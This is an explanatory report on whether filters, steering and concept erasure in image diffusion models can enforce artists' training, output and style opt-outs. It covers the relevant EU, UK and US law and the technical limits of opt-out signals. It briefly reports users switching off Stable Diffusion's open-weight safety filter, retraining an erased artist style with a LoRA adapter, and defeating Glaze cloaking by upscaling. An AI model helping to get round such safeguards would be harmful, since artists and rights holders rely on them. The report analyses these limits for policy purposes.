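# Can inference-time controls enforce artist and rights-holder opt-outs in generative models?

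## What an opt-out can ask for and where a model can enforce it

Generative image models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. Developers took much of this material from the public web, often without asking the people who made it. An opt-out is a request from an artist or other rights holder to limit what a developer may train on or what the finished model may produce. Musicians, writers and film studios make such requests too, but researchers have tested enforcement mostly on images.

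Nora Lind, an invented illustrator, paints night markets in watercolor, with violet shadows and a thin white line around every lantern. She keeps 300 pictures on her own website. Other people have copied about 40 of them to pinboards, fan pages and a poster shop she has never heard of.

With a training opt-out, Lind can ask a developer not to train a model on her works. With an output opt-out, she can ask that the model not reproduce a particular picture or character of hers. With a style opt-out, she can ask that it not imitate her style, even in scenes she never painted. *U Can't Gen This?* (Šarčević, Karlowicz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of protection methods, also lists unauthorized training, reproduction and style mimicry as distinct violations. The style opt-out has the least legal support, because US courts commonly treat style as an idea that copyright does not protect (Yi, 2026,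 *When Style Becomes Substance*).

Machine-readable signals on websites only partly distinguish between these requests. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) compares ten proposals for such signals. The old robots.txt file has no setting for AI, while some newer proposals let a site owner set separate permissions for training and output. None of the ten lists style as a separate option.

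### Meeting one request can leave the others unmet

If a developer honors Lind's training opt-out and drops every file from her site, it can still collect the 40 copies elsewhere. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* describes the same problem for artists in the ArtStation and DeviantArt communities, whose work people often repost without their knowledge.

Suppose the developer finds the copies as well. Her style is still within reach, because a user can teach it to the model afterwards. The usual way is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. A cheap form of fine-tuning produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that teaches a model a style or subject without changing the original weights. (Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.)

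In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on about 9 million captioned photographs, after filtering out artworks. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images and found about 70 with some art in them, such as a sculpture or a logo, but no paintings. They then trained LoRA adapters for 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings each. When they asked people which of two images better matched an artist's style, 76.2% chose the adapted model's image over one from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a lot of art and prompted with the artist's name. The researchers had picked artists with distinct styles and chosen consistent paintings, which probably helped, but Lind's 40 stray copies would still be about enough for this kind of imitation.

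The opposite has also happened, with a style disappearing from a model's output while the works, by most accounts, stayed in its training data. The Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski was one of the most popular names in image prompts, appearing in more than 93,000 of them. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" stopped working. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, relayed the founder's explanation that the company had changed how the tool encodes and receives data and had not filtered out the artists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* likewise says that the pictures remained but the new text encoder no longer linked them to names. The Decoder also reported that nobody had selectively removed artists from the data.

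Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* that version 2.1 imitated Rutkowski poorly, and cite a conflicting report that the developer had excluded his work from training. The founder was better placed to know, so the first account is more likely right, at least for version 2.0. But weak imitation is consistent with both accounts, so if a model suddenly stopped imitating Lind's style, she could not conclude that anyone had honored her training opt-out.

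Copying a work and imitating a style also call for different controls. A developer could compare each finished image with Lind's 300 pictures and withhold near-duplicates, but new night markets with violet shadows would still get through. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification (2026)* describes style mimicry as closer to re-rendering a scene than to copying an existing work. A block on Lind's name can miss copies, because it stops a user who types "Nora Lind" but not one who describes a particular painting of hers closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Šarčević and colleagues report that researchers have done this with Stable Diffusion for some existing artworks. The scattered copies of Lind's work increase the risk, since models reproduce an image more easily when it occurs many times in the training data. Roughly 700 million of the two billion images in the LAION-2B training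 set are duplicates.

Some outputs fall under more than one opt-out request. May (2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* that New Yorker-style cartoons from ChatGPT carried the signatures of real cartoonists. One showed Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, with Brendan Loper's "BLOPER" in the corner. The cartoon was new, but it imitated the New Yorker style and copied Loper's signature. A check only for whole copied pictures could easily miss the signature.

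### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Most experiments on these requests use text-to-image diffusion models. These models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written prompt.

To train a diffusion model, a developer takes a captioned picture and adds a known amount of random noise to it. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and predicts the added noise. The training program measures the squared difference between the predicted and real noise, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across the whole dataset, at every noise level from faint grain to pure static. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture to save computation, and a separate text encoder turns the caption into numbers the network can use.

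If Lind's name appears in captions for images with her lanterns and violet shadows, training adjusts the network's weights to link the two, because the link helps it predict the noise. Users can then prompt for her style by name. If Lind opts out after training, the developer can't remove her work from the model by deleting a folder, because the model has no separate store of her pictures and the weights that carry her style are also used to generate many other images.

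Generation reverses the process. The program starts with pure noise, then repeats a cycle, often for a few dozen steps, in which the network predicts the noise and the program removes part of it. A decoder then expands the compressed result into a full-size image.

Left at that, the model tends to follow the prompt loosely. Developers therefore use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced and which, according to *Generative Models (2026)*, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted. During training the developer randomly blanks out some of the captions, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the program asks for both predictions and combines them:

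guided prediction = e(empty) + w[e(prompt) − e(empty)]

Here e(prompt) is the noise the network predicts when it has the prompt, e(empty) is its prediction with a blank one, and w is the guidance weight. A real prediction consists of thousands of numbers, but one is enough to see the effect. Let e(empty) be 0.20 and e(prompt) be 0.30, so that the prompt makes a difference of 0.10. With w = 7.5, a common setting, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. With w = 1 it would be 0.30, the plain prediction for the prompt, and with w = 0 the prompt would have no effect. A large w exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes, and images follow it more closely at some cost in variety. (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their w is one lower. Their 6.5 gives the same 0.95.)

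If the prompt is only Lind's name, the term in brackets is the direction in which her name shifts the image. A developer who can compute that direction can also subtract it, which is why the term matters for opt-outs.

### Where the four controls act

A developer can intervene at four points. The earliest is training-data exclusion, which keeps opted-out works out of the dataset before training. It is the only one of the four that literally satisfies a training opt-out.

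After training, a developer can use concept erasure, which edits the model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen style, object or person. Steering changes the model's internal signals during generation to move the image away from a chosen concept, for instance by subtracting the effect of Lind's name at each step. Finally, filters work outside the model and don't change the generation process. A prompt filter blocks or alters a request before generation starts, and an output filter examines the finished picture and may withhold it.

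Steering and the two filters are inference-time controls because they act while a trained model answers a request and leave its weights unchanged. Concept erasure is not strictly an inference-time control, because it changes the weights before anyone uses the model. It still belongs in the comparison because it addresses the same output and style requests and is also applied after the model has learned the style. A developer who has missed the chance to exclude a work from training will choose between erasure and the inference-time methods.

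The two approaches can use the same arithmetic. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, took the bracketed term from the guidance formula, reversed its sign, and trained a copy of the model to make the reversed prediction by itself. This training builds into the weights a change that steering would have to make again for every image.

The computation required for retraining is a large part of why people look for alternatives to excluding works from training data. Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data its developer had filtered for explicit images, took 150,000 hours of processor time. Their own erasure method took 1,000 small updates. No developer will repeat a full training run each time an illustrator opts out. Hutiri and colleagues argue that controls applied after training can also be more selective,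 because consent to training is a single yes or no that covers all later uses, whereas a check at generation could allow some uses of an artist's work and refuse others.

Inference-time controls cannot enforce an opt-out from training, because they act after training is over. Even if a control keeps every trace of Lind out of the output, her training opt-out has still failed if the developer used her pictures. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* about the filters they tested, which do not undo a model's training on protected content. Inference-time controls therefore cannot meet one of Lind's three requests, and the open question is how well they serve the other two.

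### Who runs the model

A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, so users send prompts and receive pictures without holding the weights. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. A control that is hard to bypass on a hosted model can therefore be easy to bypass on an open-weight one.

The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images. Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. Steering has the same weakness, since it is also an extra step in a program that the user runs. With a hosted model, the provider controls that program and can add to it over time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes protections that build on those of the previous version and add safeguards for new risks.

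In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts for well-known characters, celebrities and logos to 14 image models. The three open-weight models, which they ran on their own machines, refused none of the prompts. All eleven hosted models refused some, at rates from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Hosting lets a provider keep a control in place, but some providers barely use that ability. The test did not cover artists' styles, so it does not show how often a hosted model would refuse a request for Lind's.

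Exclusion and erasure persist in a downloaded model because their effects are in the weights. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not get around erasure even with access to the weights. The photographs-only experiment gives a reason to doubt that. If a model trained without paintings could learn an artist's style from a few dozen examples, teaching a model a style that had been erased from it should not be much harder.

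After Stable Diffusion stopped responding to Rutkowski's name, a user called Lykon trained a LoRA adapter on his style and posted it on the model-sharing site CivitAI, even though Rutkowski had publicly asked for his work to be left out (Harrison Dupré, *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*). "This isn't perfect but it's close enough," Lykon wrote, and offered to take the adapter down if the artist asked. Removing it would not have stopped others from making another. A hosted provider can prevent this on its own service by not letting users load adapters, but it can't control what people do with somebody else's open-weight model.

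### How experiments measure a missing style

Researchers who test these controls rely on a few automatic scores.

- CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a form that allows direct comparison.
- Style classifier accuracy is the share of generated images that an image-recognition program assigns to the artist whose name was in the prompt, so a successful style control pushes it down.
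- The style similarity score, or CSD (from Contrastive Style Descriptors), measures how alike two images are in features such as color, texture and brushwork, while trying to ignore what they depict.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower figure means a closer match.

Tests need more than one of these measures. A control that turned every picture into a gray blur would remove Lind's style completely, but CLIP score and FID would show the damage.

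CSD comes closest to measuring what a style opt-out covers. After looking through images for 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Yet the adapters that Ren and colleagues trained averaged only 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion given the artist's name, and people preferred the adapters' images for style about three times in four. A drop in CSD within one experiment is therefore better evidence that a style has been suppressed than a score below 0.5.

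## What the law requires at training and at output

European law treats copying a work to train a model and showing a user a copy of it as separate acts with separate rules. If a developer breaks the rule on training, blocking the output later doesn't undo the breach. The law is less clear when a model can still reproduce a work but has a filter to stop it. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed on whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy.

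### What Article 4 permits and what a reservation forbids

The training rule is in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Copying a protected work normally requires the rights holder's permission. Article 4 makes an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, commercially or not, and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires.

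The exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for works on the public web can mean a machine-readable notice. In Europe, this reservation is the legal form of a training opt-out. If Lind puts a valid one on her site and a developer in the EU still copies her 300 pictures for training, the developer loses the exception and needs a license or some other legal ground. The reservation covers copying rather than learning, but a developer has to copy a picture to train a model on it.

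Courts have had to decide what counts as a machine-readable opt-out. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German non-profit behind the image datasets used for Stable Diffusion, because it had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo site whose terms prohibited automated use. Hamburg's Higher Regional Court ruled against him in December 2025, partly because he had not shown that software could interpret such terms in 2021, when LAION made the copy. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, has since interpreted the term more broadly. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he accepts robots.txt and Google's Google-Extended setting, and thinks that even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them, so terms like the stock-photo site's might qualify today.

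*AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) summarizes the Kneschke case as showing that non-profit research bodies can lawfully scrape works to build training datasets. Article 3 of the directive gives them their own exception, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Lind's reservation would therefore not stop a body like LAION from collecting her pictures. A company that then downloaded the same pictures for a commercial model would be making its own copies and would need to rely on Article 4 for them.

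A reservation can also come too late to keep work out of training. Suppose a developer copied Lind's pictures in 2023 and she added her reservation in 2026. The copies were probably lawful because the site carried no reservation when they were made, and Article 4 gives her no clear right to have the finished model retrained. A block on outputs may be the most she can get, though the reservation itself does not entitle her to one.

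Some lawyers doubt that the exception covers generative AI at all, and Verfassungsblog (2025) described the debate as still open. They argue that legislators in 2019 were thinking of software that analyzes works, not software that produces competing ones. Against this, the definition is broad, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations, which would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with their training. If the doubters are right, developers would need permission for every work, including those whose owners had reserved nothing.

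### Why an output filter comes too late

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* separates "training" into several acts. A developer first collects and cleans the works, which puts ordinary copies on its disks. The training program then makes short-lived copies in memory and overwrites them as it runs. The result is a file of weights, and the developer can then delete the original collection.

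If Lind had reserved her rights, the infringement happened when the developer first copied one of her files to disk. Filtering the model's outputs later would not change that, nor would deleting the files after training.

Developers have an argument for moving the control to the output, but it is mostly about what the law should be. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) points out that copyright still applies to what a trained system generates, and concludes that the training stage is not necessarily the most effective place to protect rights holders. This argument has some merit, because a customer who gets a near-copy of one of Lind's paintings from a chatbot has no reason to buy the print, whereas a copy on a training server doesn't directly cost Lind a sale. But Article 4 doesn't let a developer use output controls in place of honoring opt-outs at training,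 and Biga calls the EU's opt-out balanced and wants clearer, standardized reservations.

Many developers train in the United States, which gives them a stronger defense because Article 4 governs copying in the EU. A recital to the AI Act says that companies offering general-purpose models in Europe should respect reservations wherever they train. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties by themselves, so it is uncertain how far this one extends European copyright.

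### The Szpunar opinion

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the court's judges before they rule, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, says that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and repeated them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on a right, separate from copyright, that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. It does not claim copyright in the articles, as *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains. A Budapest court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

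Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two training questions because he considered them hypothetical. According to the Court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right wouldn't cover it anyway.

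He still gave a view on them for completeness. In his view, training on protected works involves copying them, and the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits it. The point about copying matters for opt-outs because without copying, a rights holder would have nothing to reserve. According to Cornelißen, he attached three limits: developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, may not break through technical protection, and must respect machine-readable reservations.

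In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considers the copying before and during training separately from the question of whether the trained model is itself a copy. He addresses that question in the hypothetical part of the opinion, where he warns that some of his views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges follow his advice, their ruling will leave the question open. Eleonora Rosati, a Stockholm law professor whose work he cites, says in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) that he cautions against overly broad conclusions.

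Most of his advice concerns live retrieval, where Gemini can answer a question about the news by fetching current web pages and building its answer from them, without further training. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article, but in his view live retrieval can infringe a publisher's right in two situations. One is when the chatbot gets to the article unlawfully, for example by going around a paywall or a block on scraping. The other is when the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

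Like Company's example probably fails this test. Its site had reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-meter pool and critics who feared for the animals, neither of which the article mentioned.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if infringing reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter that reuse credibly and effectively. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that Szpunar thought Google seemed to have such measures. A good output filter could therefore protect a provider from liability for close paraphrases, but it would not excuse the provider if its bot had bypassed a paywall to get the article.

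The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges had only begun to deliberate when he delivered it, and as of mid-November 2026 they had neither ruled nor set a date.

### Whether a model contains copies

Two courts had reached this question a year earlier, within a week of each other. In Munich, the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT return the lyrics almost word for word. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court took this as evidence that the models had memorized them. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court found two infringements, one in the chatbot's answers and one inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Storing the lyrics only as probability values still counted as reproduction, because EU law covers reproduction "in any form".

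The text-and-data-mining exception did not protect OpenAI because, according to the law firm Peterka Partners, the court held that it does not cover memorization. The ruling was open to appeal. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticizes the court for accepting that the exception covers assembling training data but then treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from the weights as infringement. Wyczik argues that this stretches "reproduction" too far and undermines the exception.

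The Munich court has since applied the same reasoning to music in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno, where one matching output per work was enough. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the matching songs with its prompts. The legal news site Conventus Law reports that the court disagreed because repeating an identical prompt does not push a model toward a particular result.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs, because Stability had used a filter to block the prompts Getty complained of, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that offering the model in Britain amounted to importing and distributing an infringing copy.

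Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument on November 4, 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never stored Getty's photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty taking the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA had outputs that matched specific lyrics, while Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. The Munich court also applied a general right against reproduction, while the London court applied a narrower right against dealing in infringing copies. An artist who could show that a model regenerates a particular painting might do better in England than Getty did.

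Suppose a hosted model can redraw one of Lind's market scenes almost exactly, and its provider installs an output filter that always catches it. On the Munich view, the model still infringes because the weights contain a copy, which the filter only hides. The provider would need a license or would have to remove the picture from the weights, either by retraining or by using an erasure method that actually deletes it. On the London view, the weights are not a copy, so if the picture never reaches a user, Lind has few remaining grounds to sue in Britain.

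Under the Munich view, however, Lind could have a valid claim and no way to prove it. GEMA used outputs to prove memorization, and a working filter would block the outputs she would need to do the same. If the model's weights were open, she could run them without the filter and check the outputs.

### What developers have promised under the EU code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code's copyright chapter deals with rights reservations and infringing outputs in separate measures.

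To respect rights reservations, signatories promise that their web crawlers will read and follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. They also promise not to circumvent paywalls or similar barriers, and to keep their crawlers off sites that authorities recognize as persistently infringing copyright. The reservation measure covers crawlers that a company runs or that others run on its behalf. It helps less when a company uses a dataset that someone else has already collected, which is how many image models got their training images.

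Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to keep their models' outputs from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to forbid infringing uses in their terms, or in the documentation for open-source models. The safeguards protect rights holders whether or not they have opted out. The code separately requires signatories to honor opt-outs, including those in robots.txt, so even a perfect output filter would not be enough to comply, and neither measure covers imitation of a style.

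### Who should bear the cost

Rights holders argue that if blocking outputs were enough to honor an opt-out, developers could train on everything without paying, and rights holders would have nothing to sell. In a 2026 survey by the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations, reported by Stockholm University, more than nine in ten respondents said that generative AI had already hurt earnings. The respondents were the federation's own members, which represent authors, artists and publishers, so the figure is better evidence of how they see the problem than of the size of the loss. The same study found a growing market for training licenses, which a rule accepting filters in place of permission would undercut.

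They also complain that reserving rights can be expensive. Szpunar thinks publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. Schrepel finds this unconvincing and points to another passage of the same opinion, where Szpunar acknowledges that Google's bots serve both search and chatbot answers, so a site that blocks them may suffer in search results. A chatbot company can replace one publisher with another, while the publisher may lose most of its readers. The EU code only encourages companies with search engines to prevent this harm. Lind, who relies on search for visitors to her site, would have even less bargaining power than a newspaper.

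Developers reply that nobody can negotiate separately with millions of copyright owners. For Biga, the opt-out's main advantage is that developers don't need a license for every piece of content. Some independent scholars share part of the worry. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while questions of creators' consent and the division of revenue remain unresolved. The warning is fair for large licensing deals, which can easily pass over individual illustrators, but it doesn't make a filter equivalent to consent.

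The European Parliament sided largely with the rights holders in March 2026. It adopted a resolution calling for fair payment, for disclosure of the works used in training, and for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the European market, wherever its developer trained it. The resolution is not binding and leaves Article 4 unchanged.

Unlike Article 4, Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works for training in the UK generally needs a license. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Artists and publishers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said that it no longer had a preferred option. British rights holders are in principle better protected than those in the EU, since they don't have to reserve their rights, but the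 Getty case shows that this helps little when the training happens abroad.

### Output safeguards in American fair-use rulings

US law has no formal reservation of rights that lets artists opt out of training. If a developer trains on copyrighted work without permission, its main defense is fair use. Courts decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. An artist's opt-out does not settle any of these factors, but output safeguards can affect whether a court finds fair use.

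In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Anthropic used software to keep infringing text from reaching users, and the plaintiffs did not claim that any had reached them. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. His reasoning did not extend to the pirated books that Anthropic had collected for a permanent library, and filtering outputs could not excuse that copying. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Meta's model reproduced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when prompted adversarially, which also helped Meta's case.

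Output safeguards do not guarantee a successful fair-use defense. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool using editorial summaries from Thomson Reuters, but the tool never displayed them to users. Judge Stephanos Bibas counted this in Ross's favor when he considered the amount taken, but he rejected the fair-use defense in February 2025, mainly because Ross was building a competing product. Ross appealed. American courts therefore treat a filter as one piece of evidence among several, whereas under Article 4 a filter does not excuse a developer who ignored a valid reservation.

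### Why style usually falls outside the law

Lind's style opt-out covers the way she paints, not just copies of her work, and copyright does not protect a style. The US statute excludes ideas and methods, and European law likewise protects particular works, not an artist's way of working. If Lind could own watercolor night markets with violet shadows, she could stop other painters from working that way, including those who learned it from the same teachers.

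A generated picture infringes if it takes enough of the original expression in one of Lind's paintings, even if the program drew every line anew. In a furniture case in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must ask whether someone has recognizably taken the creative elements of the protected work, and that a similar overall impression is not enough. Under that test, a new scene in her palette would probably be safe, but one that repeated the stalls, figures and lanterns of a particular painting might not be.

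Other laws protect the marks that identify an artist. In London, Getty won only a narrow trademark finding about its watermark, which had appeared on some images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. A copied signature like Brendan Loper's might support a similar claim, or one for false endorsement, but neither claim would prevent an unsigned imitation.

A style opt-out therefore often depends on company policy or a contract. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, it refused requests for the style of a living artist but allowed the broader styles of studios. No statute required this policy, and OpenAI can change it. A contract is harder to change. Lind could license her pictures to a developer on condition that it blocks her name in prompts, much as Anthropic agreed with music publishers to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics. But a contract binds only its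 parties, and developers may never offer one to an illustrator whose work they have little need for.

Copyright can still restrict some imitation indirectly, when the imitation requires copying. Anyone who trains a LoRA adapter on Lind's style has to copy some of her pictures first. In the EU, a valid reservation would take that copying outside the Article 4 exception, even though no one owns the style. Lind would then have a claim against the adapter's maker, if she could find them, but probably not against someone who got the same look by describing violet shadows and white-edged lanterns in a prompt.

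## Keeping works out of the training data

Suppose Lind puts a machine-readable reservation on her website this month. The reservation keeps her pictures out of a future model only if crawlers obey it, the developer finds the copies other people have posted, and someone deletes all of them from the stored dataset before training starts. It has no effect on a model that finished training last year.

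### Where an artist can put the signal

The oldest signal, robots.txt, applies to a location. It is a short text file in a website's top folder where the owner lists crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and the pages each may visit. Lind could use it to turn away OpenAI's GPTBot and any other company's crawler whose name she knows. The file would cover the 300 pictures on her own site but not the 40 copies elsewhere.

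An artist would have to rely on other site owners to opt out the copies of her work that they host. *A Thousand Times No*, a panel discussion of opt-outs (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), reports that copyright owners raised this problem with the US Copyright Office. They said that if an artist licenses a picture to another company, that company also has to keep an opt-out on its own site, and that a pirate site won't do so.

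French publishers developed a newer signal, the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), to express the EU reservation. It is also mainly a location signal, since the site owner puts a small file at a standard address. Few sites use it. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found the file on 6 of 502 publishers' sites, of which four were French and one was IPTC's own.

A signal attached to an image file can in principle stay with the picture when the file is copied. Photo agencies have long recorded the creator's name and the rights terms in image file fields that IPTC maintains. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has a more elaborate version, a cryptographically signed statement inside the file that can include a refusal of AI training. If the poster shop copied Lind's original file, its copy could contain either kind of notice.

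The metadata would often be lost when a picture is shared or copied. X removes it from pictures shared there, according to *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, an essay by a composer who wants developers to ask permission first. A screenshot doesn't include it either. A signature also proves only who signed the file, so signing a copy of Lind's painting doesn't make a fan its owner.

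A registry keeps the opt-out in a separate database, which developers check before they train. The company Spawning runs one called Do Not Train. *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, lists the registry's faults as downtime, slow lookups and no check on whether people own what they register. Artists who want to opt out single images have to search limited collections by hand or use a browser extension, so Lind would have to find her 40 copies herself.

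These systems don't share a vocabulary, either. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, lets owners set separate permissions for AI training, for use in an AI system's answers and for search. Other schemes divide the uses differently, so a crawler can find conflicting instructions for one page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, has been trying to define common terms. *LAION Round 2*, written by one of the draft's editors and published by Wolters Kluwer, reports that by December 2025 the draft contained two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and that neither was close to agreement. At an earlier workshop on AI opt-outs, whose report the IETF hosts, people who worried about AI losing data and people who wanted more control over their content quickly agreed that the current state of opt-outs was hurting both groups.

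### Artists who cannot block crawlers, and crawlers that ignore them

Many artists never send an opt-out signal. Researchers at UC San Diego and the University of Chicago surveyed 203 visual artists and examined more than 1,100 professional artists' websites for a study presented in 2025. Patringenaru reports in the University of California's own account of the study that 96% of the artists wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60% were not familiar with robots.txt.

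Knowing about it would not have helped many of them. More than three quarters of the websites ran on third-party platforms, most of which don't let their customers edit the file. Squarespace was the only platform with a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, and only 17% of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on.

A low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence of consent. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10% did, according to the composer's essay. If musicians are like the artists in the survey, many of the other 90% didn't know about the choice or didn't understand how to make it.

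Even if an artist manages to set up robots.txt, crawlers can ignore it because the file only states a request. The researchers found that big companies' crawlers generally complied. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was the only one they could clearly show did not. The operators of many other crawlers claimed to comply, but the researchers could not confirm it. Most AI assistants' crawlers ignored the file. This is a bigger problem for newspapers than for Lind's training opt-out, since these crawlers mainly fetch pages to help answer questions.

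A network provider can go further and refuse a crawler's connection. Cloudflare offers this as a setting, and 5.7% of the sites on its network had turned it on at the time of the study. The setting works only against crawlers that Cloudflare recognizes. The researchers wanted providers to publish lists of the crawlers they block.

Some artists have stopped relying on developers' cooperation. In the survey, 60% had cut back on what they post and 51% posted only low-resolution images. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes illustrators who have paused posting there or are thinking of moving to Patreon or Substack, partly because of Meta's proposed changes to its terms of service. Keeping a picture offline is about the only measure here that works whatever developers do, but illustrators find clients by showing their work.

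Two thirds of the surveyed artists had used Glaze, a cloaking tool built by the research team's University of Chicago members. Glaze changes a picture's pixels slightly, so that the painting looks almost the same to people but a model picks up features of another style. If Lind cloaked her night markets and someone trained an adapter on them, the adapter should learn the wrong look. Cloaking doesn't stop a crawler from taking the picture, so it doesn't enforce a training opt-out. Its protection against imitation is also weak. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind got around Glaze and similar tools with simple methods such as upscaling the cloaked pictures. Imitators can also keep trying new methods on copies that people have already saved, which the artist can't re-cloak. Cloaking may still deter a careless imitator, but artists shouldn't count on it to stop one who makes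 an effort.

### Finding the copies in a stored dataset

To honor Lind's opt-out for copies on other people's sites or in a dataset someone else collected years ago, a developer has to recognize her pictures without any label.

Content fingerprints are meant to make this possible. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the picture itself, so nobody can strip it out of a copy. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes how a registry could use the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). Lind would run a program on her 300 files, enter the codes in the registry and mark them as opted out. A developer would compute a code for every picture in its dataset, look each one up and discard the matches. The ISCC combines several codes, including one for the exact file and one for its content. The content code should still match after resizing, compression, moderate cropping or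 small edits.

The poster shop's resized scan should therefore match, but a phone photo of the poster on a bedroom wall might not. The composer thinks automatic recognition isn't good enough because it misses altered versions and works that form part of something larger, such as a composition within a recording. Bitkom makes the opposite objection, that the ISCC is prone to collisions, in which different works get codes similar enough to match. It argues that even a modest error rate would produce huge numbers of mistakes at web scale. Neither the composer nor Bitkom gives a measured error rate.

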